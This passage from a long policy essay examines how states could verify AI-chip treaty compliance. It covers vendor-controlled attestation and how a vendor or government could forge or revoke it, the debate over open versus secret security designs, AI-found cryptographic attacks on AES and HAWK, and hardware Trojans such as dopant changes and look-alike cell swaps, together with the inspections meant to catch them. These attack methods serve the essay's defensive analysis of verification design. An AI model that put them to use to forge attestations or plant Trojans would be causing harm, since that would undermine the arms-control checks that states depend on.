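3. The person checking sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurement, using its device key. The fresh number stops the owner from replaying an old report.
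4. The checker tests the chip's signature against the certificate, the certificate against the vendor's public root key, and the measurement against the hash of the approved program.

Nobody vouches for the vendor. The checker simply decides to trust the root key, and everything else depends on that decision.

Someone who controls the root key could therefore generate a device key on a laptop, certify it as belonging to a genuine chip, and sign any report. The forgery would pass every test in step 4 because its signatures would be valid. The vendor also signs the chip's firmware, the low-level software that helps take the measurement, so it could issue a version that runs one program and reports the hash of another. The vendor could also revoke a genuine chip's certificate, making the chip look fake.

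Suppose states A and B from the earlier example both fill their data centres with chips from a company in B, and each chip attests that it has stayed within the agreed limit. B's government then orders the company to help it cheat. For B's own data centre, the company certifies some false device keys, so A receives reports that show full compliance while B trains whatever it likes. For A's data centre, B can produce a signed report of a violation that never happened and show it to state C. A can refute the report only if the company admits the forgery.

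A government could compel even an honest vendor to undermine a mechanism it controls. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a locked iPhone, which would accept the software only if Apple signed it. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled how far such an order can go. Apple's resistance would probably do little to reassure a rival state, since intelligence agencies can make demands in secret. The United States would likewise hardly accept attestations that depended on a root key held by Huawei, since China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support intelligence work.

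Vendors can reduce the problem but not remove it. Even if each chip generates its own device key, the vendor still decides which keys to certify. If the part of the chip that holds the keys had an open design, outsiders could examine how it works, but someone would still have to vouch for each chip. Even a properly certified chip might contain a hardware Trojan.

The owner, who has physical possession of the chip, can also break the chain. In 2025 and 2026, researchers with physical access to machines undermined some of these attestations.

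### When vendor control is good enough

For export control, the United States has good reasons to use the vendor. The vendor already puts keys in its chips and has contracts with its customers, so the government can get a working system without negotiating a treaty or designing new hardware. Fleet Intelligence, for example, needed only a company announcement. The vendor must also obey American law, which is an advantage when the American government is the only party that needs assurance, though a vendor bound by B's law would alarm A.

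The opponents are also weaker. A smuggler wants to resell chips at a profit and probably can't afford a laboratory to extract a key from each one, so even imperfect checks can hurt that business. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that timed signals, backed by physical inspections, would be the most robust feasible method. The cost would be "feasible but non-trivial", and the system would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. CSET also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention.

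CSET recommends that an outside organisation, rather than the vendor, run the servers that time the signals, to avoid conflicts of interest. A company that earns money from every chip it sells has little to gain from discovering that some went to the wrong country. The outside organisation would be independent of Nvidia, which is what American regulators need, but not of the United States, because the Commerce Department would certify it.

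Deploying chip tracking quickly may also make a later treaty harder to reach. The Chinese regulator cited American tracking proposals when it summoned Nvidia, so each new tracking requirement gives China another argument against accepting American hardware for any purpose, including a treaty it might otherwise want. Export tracking may still be the right choice, since stopping smuggling may be worth more to the United States than a treaty that might never happen. But American officials should not expect China to accept a tracking system as neutral after the United States has used it to enforce export controls.

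### Where talks and joint research stand

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent told reporters, according to Reuters.

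The dispute over chips has remained separate. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the September proposal did not include export controls. In a July analysis, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably out of reach for now and recommended that each country work on AI safety in parallel, with modest goals.

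Researchers from China and the United States have started on the harder problem. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues examine how to turn broad goals for governing AI into specific claims that one country could check about the other. They discuss complementary checks based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could carry out research on verification that both would trust.

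Users of Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG had no part in the decisions that mattered, a weakness that joint research would address. A state has to take less on trust if its own cryptographers helped choose the constants and its own engineers watched the factory install the keys. Shih and colleagues describe the mechanisms as varying in maturity, and expect that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as involvement from public authorities and industry.

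## Does publishing a security design make it easier to break?

Joint research can reassure two rival states only if both can read the device's design. Once they can, other people will probably read it too, and some may use it to plan a break-in. Cryptographers usually answer this worry with Kerckhoffs's principle, but it covers less than people often assume.

### What Kerckhoffs asked for

Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. In 1883 Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, gave six requirements for a cipher that an army could rely on for years:

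1. Nobody can break it in practice, even if it is breakable in theory.
2. It does not depend on secrecy, and does no harm if the enemy gets hold of it.
3. Its users can remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.
4. It works over the telegraph.
5. It is portable, and one person can operate it.
6. It is easy to use.

The second requirement is the famous one. Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the code books, tables and machines, and he assumed the key would stay secret. His reason was that an army has to hand its code books to many officers and may lose one in any battle. He wanted the War Ministry to accept only a method that it could teach openly in military schools and that neighbouring countries were free to copy.

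He argued that a designer must not count on keeping the cipher secret. He did not claim that publishing a bad cipher improves it, or that hiding a good one is useless. He also assumed that users can easily change the key, so an army that loses its machine can pick a new key and carry on. A sealed metal case is harder to fit into this scheme, because its protection lies in how it is built.

### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

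In his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson asked whether attackers or defenders gain more from seeing a design. He borrowed a model engineers use to predict how testing makes software more reliable.

Suppose a system has many flaws, and flaw *i* has a small chance *Eᵢ* of showing up in any one test. The chance that it is still hidden after *t* tests is e^(−*Eᵢt*). Testers find the common flaws first, so progress slows down. Adding up the flaws that remain gives the chance that the next test will fail:

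*E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t*

*K* depends on how good the system was to begin with. If *K* is 1 and each test takes an hour, 10,000 hours of testing produce a system that fails about once in 10,000 hours. An attacker will then need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw.

Hiding the design makes every flaw harder to find by some factor, λ. Anderson's follow-up paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. The table uses λ = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing by the defenders.

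| Who can see the design | What the defenders' testing is worth | Time an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Neither side | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Defenders only | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

The first two rows show Anderson's result. If nobody can see the design, the defenders find only as many flaws in 10,000 hours as they would in 2,000 hours with the design. They leave flaws that an attacker with the design would find in 2,000 hours, but this attacker can't see it either and needs five times as long, so the two effects cancel.

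The same arithmetic gives the other rows, which matter more for a treaty. Secrecy helps if the defenders can see the design and the attackers can't. But state A is a likely attacker and would probably know the design already, so hiding it from independent reviewers would bring the two states closer to the situation in the bottom row.

### When nobody can patch the chip

Anderson's result holds if there are enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws are independent, people find them at random, and someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. He stressed that he had not proved that open and closed systems are equivalent in the real world.

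For a chip, the first assumption to fail is that flaws can be fixed once they are found. A manufacturer can update the software that a chip loads, but it cannot change the logic gates or the start-up code that many chips hold in permanent memory. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw called checkm8 in the start-up code of several generations of iPhone. Apple could correct it in new models but not in the phones it had already sold.

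Hardware flaws can't be repaired once the chips are made, so further testing after that mostly helps attackers. Suppose insiders test a secret design for 10,000 hours before manufacture, and an attacker without the design would need 50,000 hours to find a flaw. Publishing the design removes the attacker's handicap, and outside reviewers would have to add 40,000 hours of testing before manufacture to make up for it. Many published designs get far less review than that. But if the attacker will obtain the design anyway, publishing it gives them no advantage, and every hour of outside review is a gain. In either case, the states should publish long before manufacture, while flaws can still be fixed.

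The assumption of random searching is doubtful too. Anderson compares attackers to bandits in the Wild West, who could all attack one bank while the sheriff had to defend every bank. In his extreme example, a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one flaw and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding that flaw first. A checking device should therefore be as small and simple as possible.

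Flaws are also not always independent. Anderson's example is the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. Hardly anyone outside the payments industry looked at them for some 20 years, so the lack of known attacks in that time was not evidence that they were secure. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

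The model also depends on people reporting what they find. Anderson notes that the US government prefers to hear of flaws in some products first, so that its agencies can exploit those flaws for a while. A and B would each study the shared box closely, but whichever found a flaw might keep it secret and use it to cheat. If they want honest reports, they will need reviewers who gain by publishing, such as academics.

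### AES and TETRA

Two encryption systems from the 1990s show how the open and secret approaches have worked in practice. In 1997 the American standards institute NIST announced a public contest for a new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted 15 designs from around the world, and the contestants tried to break one another's. Cryptographers found an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry at the conference where its designers presented it. In 2000 NIST chose a cipher designed by two Belgians, and the US government later approved it for classified information.

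The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that AES has withstood every serious attempt to break it since 2001, including a great deal of unpublished testing by the NSA. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the latest attack, by the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best of its type. But it works only on a version of AES with 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling, and the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible in practice.

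TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, armies and power companies use in more than 120 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published most of the standard in the 1990s but kept the ciphers secret. Radio makers could see them only after signing a non-disclosure agreement. In the first public analysis, *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) described how they had extracted the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio.

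One of the ciphers, TEA1, shortened its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. That cut the number of possible keys from 2⁸⁰ to about 4.3 billion, which a laptop could search in under a minute. Customers didn't know the key was shortened. In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible committee, said the cipher had to be weak to meet export controls. Even the ETSI group that ran the TETRA project learned of the shortened key only when the designers delivered the cipher.

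A second serious flaw was in the published part of the standard. A TETRA radio encrypts a message by combining it with a stream of secret digits that depend on the key and the time. In a simplified version with decimal digits, a radio might encrypt the message 417 by adding the stream 385 without carrying, which gives 792. The stream must never repeat, but radios took the time from broadcasts that anyone could fake. An attacker could set a radio's clock back so that the radio used 385 again on a message the attacker could guess, such as 001. The radio would send 386. Subtracting 001 reveals the stream, and subtracting the stream from 792 without borrowing reveals the first message.

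Anyone could have found this flaw in the public documents. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secret ciphers discouraged researchers from studying TETRA at all. If so, keeping one part of a design secret may also deter researchers from reviewing the published parts.

Comparing AES with TEA1 doesn't isolate the effect of publishing a design. AES attracted more attention than almost any other cipher, and TEA1 was weak because governments wanted it weak. Secrecy hid that weakness for about 25 years but didn't cause it. Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in two other secret ciphers, TEA2 and TEA3, so designers working in secret can do competent work.

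Secrecy prevented sceptics from telling the good ciphers from the bad one. TEA3 contains an oddly built table that looked suspicious. Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers about it, and they told him, without details, that it was not a problem. An independent cryptographer, Gregor Leander, later examined the extracted cipher, called the table very poorly done and could see no way to exploit it. The two verdicts agree, but a rival state could check only Leander's reasoning.

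ETSI (2023) announced in November that it would publish all the ciphers, old and new, because public scrutiny lets people correct flaws before systems are widely deployed. Publication did not remove the political pressure for weak encryption. TEA7, the successor to TEA1, has an effective key length of only 56 bits, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, but buyers can now find that out before they choose it. Repairs have also been slow. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the fix for the repeated-stream flaw was insufficient.

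### HAWK: what two years of open review missed

AES shows how well a published design can do, but HAWK better shows how long reviewers may need to find a flaw. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist future quantum computers, and a treaty box that had to sign reports for decades would need a scheme of this kind. NIST was running another public contest to find some, and its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced on 14 May that HAWK was still a candidate after 18 months of evaluation. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes NIST's view that HAWK's main challenge was "a more complete understanding" of its "relatively novel security assumptions".

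Eleven weeks later Anthropic published an attack. Mythos had found it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in the field. HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could find a certain kind of symmetry in the grid could attack such a scheme. They had not settled whether HAWK's grid had a symmetry of this kind that could be found in practice, and Mythos found one.

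The designers had published a small version of HAWK as a practice target. The attack cut the work of breaking that version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The full-sized versions remained impractical to break, but they would have needed keys twice as long to be as safe as before, and compactness had been HAWK's main advantage. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), although Anthropic had shown them the attack in June. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists HAWK as withdrawn.

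Open review worked in one respect. The flaw was published while no product depended on HAWK, and anyone could run the attack code to confirm that it worked. But the flaw had survived two years of expert scrutiny, and Cryptography Engineering points out that the attack used well-known tools and no fundamentally new mathematics. A state laboratory could have found the flaw earlier and kept it secret.

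Two states choosing a signature scheme should therefore ask how much review it has had. Green has more confidence in ciphers like AES, which are deliberately messy, than in the newer mathematical problems behind most public-key schemes. NIST has standardised one quantum-resistant scheme, SLH-DSA, that relies only on hash functions, which are more like AES. Its signatures can be as large as 50 kilobytes, which would slow down ordinary web traffic but hardly matters for a weekly report.

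### Which security chips are open?

People have started to apply the same approach to hardware. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners launched in 2019, is a small chip that holds secret keys, checks a computer's software at startup, and can sign attestations. The project, managed by lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, publishes the chip's logic, firmware, documentation and tests. In February 2025 Google announced that the Taiwanese company Nuvoton had begun producing the chips, which were due to go into Chromebooks first.

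Caliptra does a similar job inside larger processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 for data-centre chips, and they publish its logic and firmware. A chipmaker builds Caliptra into its own product, so a customer has to take the company's word that a given processor contains it unaltered. Caliptra is the more relevant of the two for AI because its sponsors design many of the chips a treaty would cover.

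Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international design might use parts of these projects directly. They note that such projects usually have limited resources and that governments could easily provide more. The projects' licences would also suit a wary rival, since a Chinese laboratory can copy the OpenTitan design, alter it and have it made in China without asking anyone.

Neither project publishes the whole chip design. To turn published logic into silicon, a manufacturer uses its own libraries of tiny circuits and its own production rules, which it shares only under confidentiality agreements. Memory blocks are usually proprietary as well. OpenTitan's analogue circuits, including the sensors that detect physical attacks, are also closed, and the public files contain a stand-in so that people can simulate the rest. Caliptra's chipmakers add a secret number to the hardware to help scramble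 the device's master secret, and they have to keep outsiders from learning that number. Reading the published design also can't show whether a finished chip matches it.

### What a formal proof covers

Review and testing can find flaws but cannot show that none are left. Formal verification can show that a program has no flaws of a particular kind. Engineers write a precise statement of what the program must do, called a specification, and then prove mathematically that the program meets it for every possible input. A computer checks each step of the proof.

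Suppose the box in A's data centre stores its running total in a counter that resets to zero after about four billion units. Ordinary tests might never run long enough to reveal this, and A could hide a large training run by pushing the counter past its limit. An engineer who tried to prove that the total never falls would fail because of the reset and would have to fix the counter.

But the engineer has to choose the right property to prove. A proof that the program never crashes would have succeeded even with the faulty counter. If the specification left out one kind of arithmetic that the chips perform, even a perfect proof that the box meets the specification would not show that it counts all of their arithmetic.

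The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that keeps other programs apart). In 2009, after about 20 person-years of work, Australian researchers completed a proof that its roughly 9,000 lines of code meet their specification. The proof assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes. In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. seL4 was also exposed on those chips, even though its proof was intact, because the fault was in the hardware.

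AI models can now write proofs that a computer can check, which should make this work much cheaper. But Cryptography Engineering cautions that such proofs depend heavily on the wording of the statement to be proved, which human experts often have to check. The guarantee may also be narrow. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but not that it does everything its users want.

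A proof is especially useful for a treaty device because neither side has to trust its author. Each side can check the proof with its own program, even if the other side's AI wrote the proof. Experts from both sides still have to agree on the specification, but it can be far shorter than the code.

Proofs of this kind rarely cover the information a chip leaks physically. Motorola's radio kept the TETRA ciphers in a protected part of the processor, encrypted with AES. Meijer and colleagues worked out the key from tiny differences in how long the chip took to decrypt. They did this without breaking AES itself, and the program computed the right answers throughout.

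### Should the tamper protection stay secret?

The argument for secrecy is strongest for the physical defences around the chip. A typical design wraps the chip in a mesh of fine wires, and the device wipes its keys if anyone cuts a wire. Other sensors detect light, unusual voltages or extreme cold. There is no mathematical proof of how hard such an enclosure is to open. Aarne and Petrie call physical defences "much less amenable to formal verification" than software or chip logic, and worry that a designer could hide a subtle weakness in them more easily than in a cipher.

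Publishing the layout of the wires lets an attacker plan a hole between them. Without the layout, the attacker may have to destroy several devices to find out where the wires run, and each failed attempt risks discovery. When evaluators in the smart-card industry score how hard an attack on a card would be, they award points for the confidential design information that the attacker would need. Publication loses those points, and there is no proof of security to make up for them.

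This protection would be weak against a rival state, though. A already knows the layout if it helped to design the case, and otherwise it can open a few boxes and look. In 2010 one American engineer, Christopher Tarnovsky, showed that he had got past the mesh of a widely used Infineon security chip after months of work, practising on cheap spare copies. A government laboratory could do the same with better equipment and more staff.

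If B's inspectors take a box away and open it, they also need a drawing of the layout to tell an approved case from one that A has modified. Keeping the drawing from B would hinder the party that most needs to examine the box.

Secrecy still has some value. A and B both have reason to fear thieves from other countries or criminal groups, who may have neither the drawings nor boxes to practise on. The two states could share the layout only with reviewers they both accept, but State C would then have to rely on those reviewers when it judged an accusation. Aarne and Petrie propose more openness, letting security researchers obtain randomly selected devices to attack. That seems better for the first versions, because a metal case can't be proved secure and experience of failed and successful attacks is the closest substitute.

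Designers can also keep the secret in each individual box instead of in the design. In 2018 German researchers described an envelope whose fine electrical properties vary by chance from one copy to the next. The device inside measures its envelope and computes its key from the result. Drilling through the envelope changes the measurements, which destroys the key. The design can be public because it does not reveal the measurements of any particular copy. This gives a physical case something close to the changeable key that Kerckhoffs required, although it still takes laboratory attacks to find out how small a hole would go unnoticed.

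### How AI bug-finding changes the balance

AI probably weakens the case for secrecy. In Anderson's terms, λ measures how many times harder an attacker's job is without the design. A model that can work out what a program does from its machine code, or help reconstruct a circuit from photographs, brings λ closer to 1. Little-studied designs may be most at risk. Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use have had too little scrutiny and may contain weaknesses that AI will soon find.

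AI also makes permanent hardware riskier, whether or not the design is open. If reviewers spend 10,000 hours examining a chip before manufacture and attackers later get tools that search 100 times faster, the attackers can match that work in 100 hours. A box built in 2027 to last ten years would face models that nobody could have tested it against. Designers can prepare by putting as little as possible into permanent logic and leaving the cipher and signature scheme in software that both states can agree to replace.

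Access to the best models matters too. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and also gave the US government and industry partners advance copies of its results. This is ordinary practice for an American company, but if the flaw had been in a shared treaty device, the US government could have known about it before China's. Two states that rely on the same design might want a rule that anyone who finds a flaw must tell both at once, though neither could be sure the other's laboratories were following it.

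Checking the flaws that the models find is starting to take longer than finding them. Mythos developed its AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct. They confirmed the HAWK attack much faster because they could run it and watch it recover a key. A state that wanted to delay an agreement could submit hundreds of plausible flaws and insist that experts examine each one. The parties could discourage this by prioritizing reports that include a working attack or a machine-checked proof, and by agreeing before installation on a date to replace every box.

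## Can a state check that a chip matches its published design?

Even if reviewers have found every flaw in the box's design and states A and B have agreed on a final version, the chips they install will still come from a factory and have parts too small to see through an ordinary microscope. Either state's agents might have planted a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit that would not appear in the published design.

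### From source code to a sealed package

Engineers write a chip's logic as source code, which is the part that OpenTitan and similar projects publish. Design software translates the code into standard cells, small ready-made circuits from a library for the foundry that will make the chip. One cell might compute AND, and another might store a single bit. The software then arranges the cells, draws the wires between them and saves a layout file, which gives the exact shape of every layer. An attacker has an opening at each step:

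| Step | What happens | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers write code and license finished blocks from other firms | Hide a function in the code or in a licensed block |
| Design tools | Software turns the code into cells and wires | Rig the software to add or change cells |
| Handover | The design company sends the layout file to the foundry | Edit the file in transit or on the foundry's server |
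| Masks | A mask shop makes a stencil for each layer | Alter a stencil, and so every chip made with it |
| Fabrication | The foundry prints the layers onto silicon | Change the chemistry of selected transistors |
| Packaging and testing | A firm seals each chip in a case and tests it | Substitute another chip, or copy its keys |
| Delivery | Couriers take the chips to the customer | Swap the parcel |

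Some of these attacks need only one person. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that anyone who can edit the layout file can swap one cell for another, and the rest of the foundry will then manufacture the change in good faith. Hoag (2024) writes in *Left of Fab* that the steps before fabrication have received little academic scrutiny, perhaps because companies keep their methods secret.

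### Thompson's compiler

Reading the source code doesn't protect against rigged design tools. Ken Thompson explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, using the example of a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run.

1. Thompson changed a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password. The login program's own source code stayed clean.
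2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could still have found the trick. So he made a second change: whenever the compiler translated a new copy of itself, it inserted both changes.
3. He translated this version once, installed the result and deleted both changes from the source code.

After that, all the source code was clean, but every new compiler still added the password. A rigged chip-design program could likewise recognise the circuit that signs reports and weaken it, and reviewers would find no sign of this in the published code.

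Having more than one party check is a good defence. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler showed that a programmer can expose Thompson's trick by rebuilding the suspect compiler using a second, unrelated one and comparing the results bit by bit. Chip designers have a similar tool, the equivalence checker, which tests mathematically whether a network of cells computes the same function as the source code. A and B could each run their own checker on the same file. A change to the digital logic would then go undetected only if both checkers missed it, so the two states can trust the layout file about as much as the published code. Comparing the file with the silicon is harder.

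### Testing a finished chip

The cheapest check is to run the chip and compare its outputs with a simulation of the design. This catches most manufacturing faults, but it can miss a Trojan, a malicious hidden circuit that stays inactive until the chip receives a specific input. If that input is a 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to find it.

Another method compares the chip's power use or timing with that of a chip known to be good. It usually misses any Trojan smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design, so a chip with a million cells could hide a hundred extra ones. The tester also needs a good chip to compare against, and can't be sure of having one without inspecting it.

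### A Trojan with no extra parts

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes Trojans that need no extra transistors or wires. Inspectors used to assume that every Trojan would need them, and that a microscope would therefore reveal it. Foundries "dope" silicon with traces of other elements to make some regions n-type and others p-type, and a transistor works only if the right type is in the right place. An inverter, for example, turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If someone swaps the dopants in parts of its two transistors, it always outputs 1, but the wires and the outlines of the transistors stay the same.

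Becker and colleagues' main target was a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. It holds two secret 128-bit numbers, uses one as a key to encrypt the other with AES, and outputs the 128-bit result. Of the 256 one-bit cells that store the secret numbers, they permanently fixed the values of 224 by changing 4 of the 32 transistors in each, or about 900 transistors in all. This left only 32 bits that could vary, so an attacker who knew the fixed values would have to try about 4.3 billion possible outputs instead of 2¹²⁸. The output still looked random to everyone else because AES scrambles its input thoroughly, and it passed the standard NIST tests for randomness.

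The Trojan could also pass the generator's self-test. On power-up, the generator runs on a known input and compares a 32-bit checksum of its output with a stored value. The attacker can try different fixed values in a simulation until the checksum matches, which takes a few billion attempts. If A's box made its signing key with such a generator, and B had planted the Trojan, B could probably work out the key and forge reports of violations.

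A second Trojan changed the power use of two gates in an encryption circuit. The circuit still gave correct answers, but in simulations its power use revealed the secret key to an attacker who knew what to measure. Researchers designed these Trojans to find out what a malicious foundry could do. At that time, nobody had publicly reported a hardware Trojan in a real product.

*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that a scanning electron microscope can reveal the altered dopants. A year earlier, Becker and colleagues had thought that even good microscopes would almost certainly miss them. Sugawara's team polished a chip down to the metal contacts just above the transistors and scanned it with the microscope's electron beam. The beam charges the contacts, and the charge depends on the dopants underneath, so some contacts look brighter than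 others.

Their chip came from an old 180 nm process. Chipmakers name each generation by a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. They estimated that 77 images would cover a small AES circuit, but distinguishing every combination of dopants could take up to 16 times as many, or about 1,200. Inspectors can therefore find this kind of Trojan in a small, old chip if they have time to take enough images. Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging an entire modern chip this way would be expensive and difficult.

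### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well ordinary microscope inspection works on four real chips. Manufacturing rigged chips would have been expensive, so the red team altered the layout files instead. It made ten changes to each file, so that the genuine chip differed from its file as if a foundry had tampered with it. In four places the chip had a working cell where the file showed only filler, and in six it had a different cell from the one shown.

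The blue team received the chips and the altered files. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the cells showed, photographed them with an electron microscope, and used software to look for cells that didn't match their labels.

| Process | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
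| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

The 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells were few enough for a person to look at each one, and dust or debris caused many of them. The three misses are more worrying because all were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, the newest of the four, and 28 nm technology was already more than a decade old in 2023.

CASA's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a news release from the research cluster in Bochum, suggested that purpose-built microscopes, clean rooms and machine learning could improve detection. But the misses might also have happened because some cells look alike, in which case sharper pictures would not be enough.

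Dorschel and colleagues separated the two explanations by combining up to 50 pictures of each type of cell, which removes most of the noise. They then compared the cells by their vias, small vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. Their method caught all 24 replaced cells from the 2023 test, including the three that the blue team had missed, but it raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65 nm chip.

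The 2023 red team chose its changes at random, but a real attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart. In the 28 nm library, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells with different functions and identical patterns of dots. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each, and the 65 nm library had some pairs that were nearly identical. Most of the look-alikes had opposite functions, such as an XOR cell, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell, which outputs 1 when they are the same.

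To see what an attacker could do with these pairs, they altered a layout of Ibex, the open processor core that OpenTitan uses. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made every permission check succeed, so any program could read protected memory. The swaps needed no new wiring. The researchers worked with design files and simulations and did not manufacture the chips. An ordinary test that tried to read forbidden memory would expose this Trojan, and a Trojan that waited for a signal before acting would need more swaps.

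Designers can fix this by telling their software never to use the look-alike cells. Banning nine cell types from the 28 nm design made it 0.013% larger and raised its power use by 0.022%. An attacker at the foundry could still insert a banned cell, but it would have to replace a cell that looked different. The fix works only against an attacker who uses only the foundry's standard cells. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against a foundry that can change anything, including the dopants.

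### Looking through the back of the chip

Examining a chip with an electron microscope destroys it, so nobody can install the chip that was examined. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer, wants people to be able to inspect the same chip they will use. Huang (2023) proposed shining infrared light into the back of a chip already on its circuit board. Silicon blocks visible light but lets through wavelengths above roughly 1,000 nm, so a slightly modified digital camera can photograph the circuits behind it.

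Light also cannot normally show features much smaller than half its wavelength, which here is about 500 nm. Huang's pictures resolve about 1,000 nm. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a post on his blog, bunnie studios, describes a machine that photographs a whole chip in minutes. On a 130 nm chip he can more or less count the gates. On a 22 nm chip a gate may be only a few pixels wide, so he can only put an upper limit on the amount of logic, to within a couple of dozen extra storage cells. He can't see individual wires or dopants on either chip.

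Infrared photographs would therefore expose a large addition to a chip but not Dorschel's two swapped cells. Huang combines the photographs with a scan chain, extra wiring that links a chip's storage cells in a line. A tester loads a pattern into the line, runs the chip for one step and reads out the result. A Trojan could detect the test and return results from an unaltered copy of the circuit, but the copy's extra gates would take up space and might show in the photographs.

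A scan chain would probably have caught the Trojan in the random-number generator, because a stuck storage cell stops test patterns from moving along the chain. Intel deliberately left scan access out of that generator because an attacker could use it to read secrets. Huang suggests letting the buyer run the scan and then permanently disable scan access.

The method requires the manufacturer to polish the back of the chip, leave it exposed and share the test patterns, which companies normally keep secret. Some of the newest manufacturing processes put power wiring on the back, where the metal would block the light.

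X-rays can show much finer detail without destroying the chip, but the sharpest methods need a particle accelerator and take hours to scan a tiny area of the chip.

### How many chips to destroy

For close inspection, then, the states have to sacrifice some chips and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose they pick each chip for inspection with probability *p*, and a batch contains *n* bad chips. One bad chip escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If the picks are independent, all *n* escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one is

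*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one device in 1,000. If an attacker has slipped in 1,000 bad chips, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To find the sampling rate for a 95% chance, set the formula equal to 0.95 and solve for *p*:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 1,000 bad chips this gives 0.3%, or about one chip in 334. With fewer bad chips the rate rises steeply:

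| Bad chips | Chance of catching one when testing 1 in 1,000 | Share to test for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% |

In a batch of 50,000, the states would destroy about 150 chips to guard against 1,000 bad ones and nearly 13,000 to guard against ten.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every bad chip they examine. If they recognise only half, the effect is the same as halving *p*, and the 63% falls to 39%. If they can't tell the Trojan's cells from genuine ones, they could test the whole batch and find nothing.

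Testing a sample of chips protects B much better than it protects A. A would probably need thousands of bad chips to hide a large training run, but B, as Aarne and Petrie note, may need only one to steal a model. If B has planted ten leaky chips, testing a random one in 1,000 will miss all ten 99% of the time.

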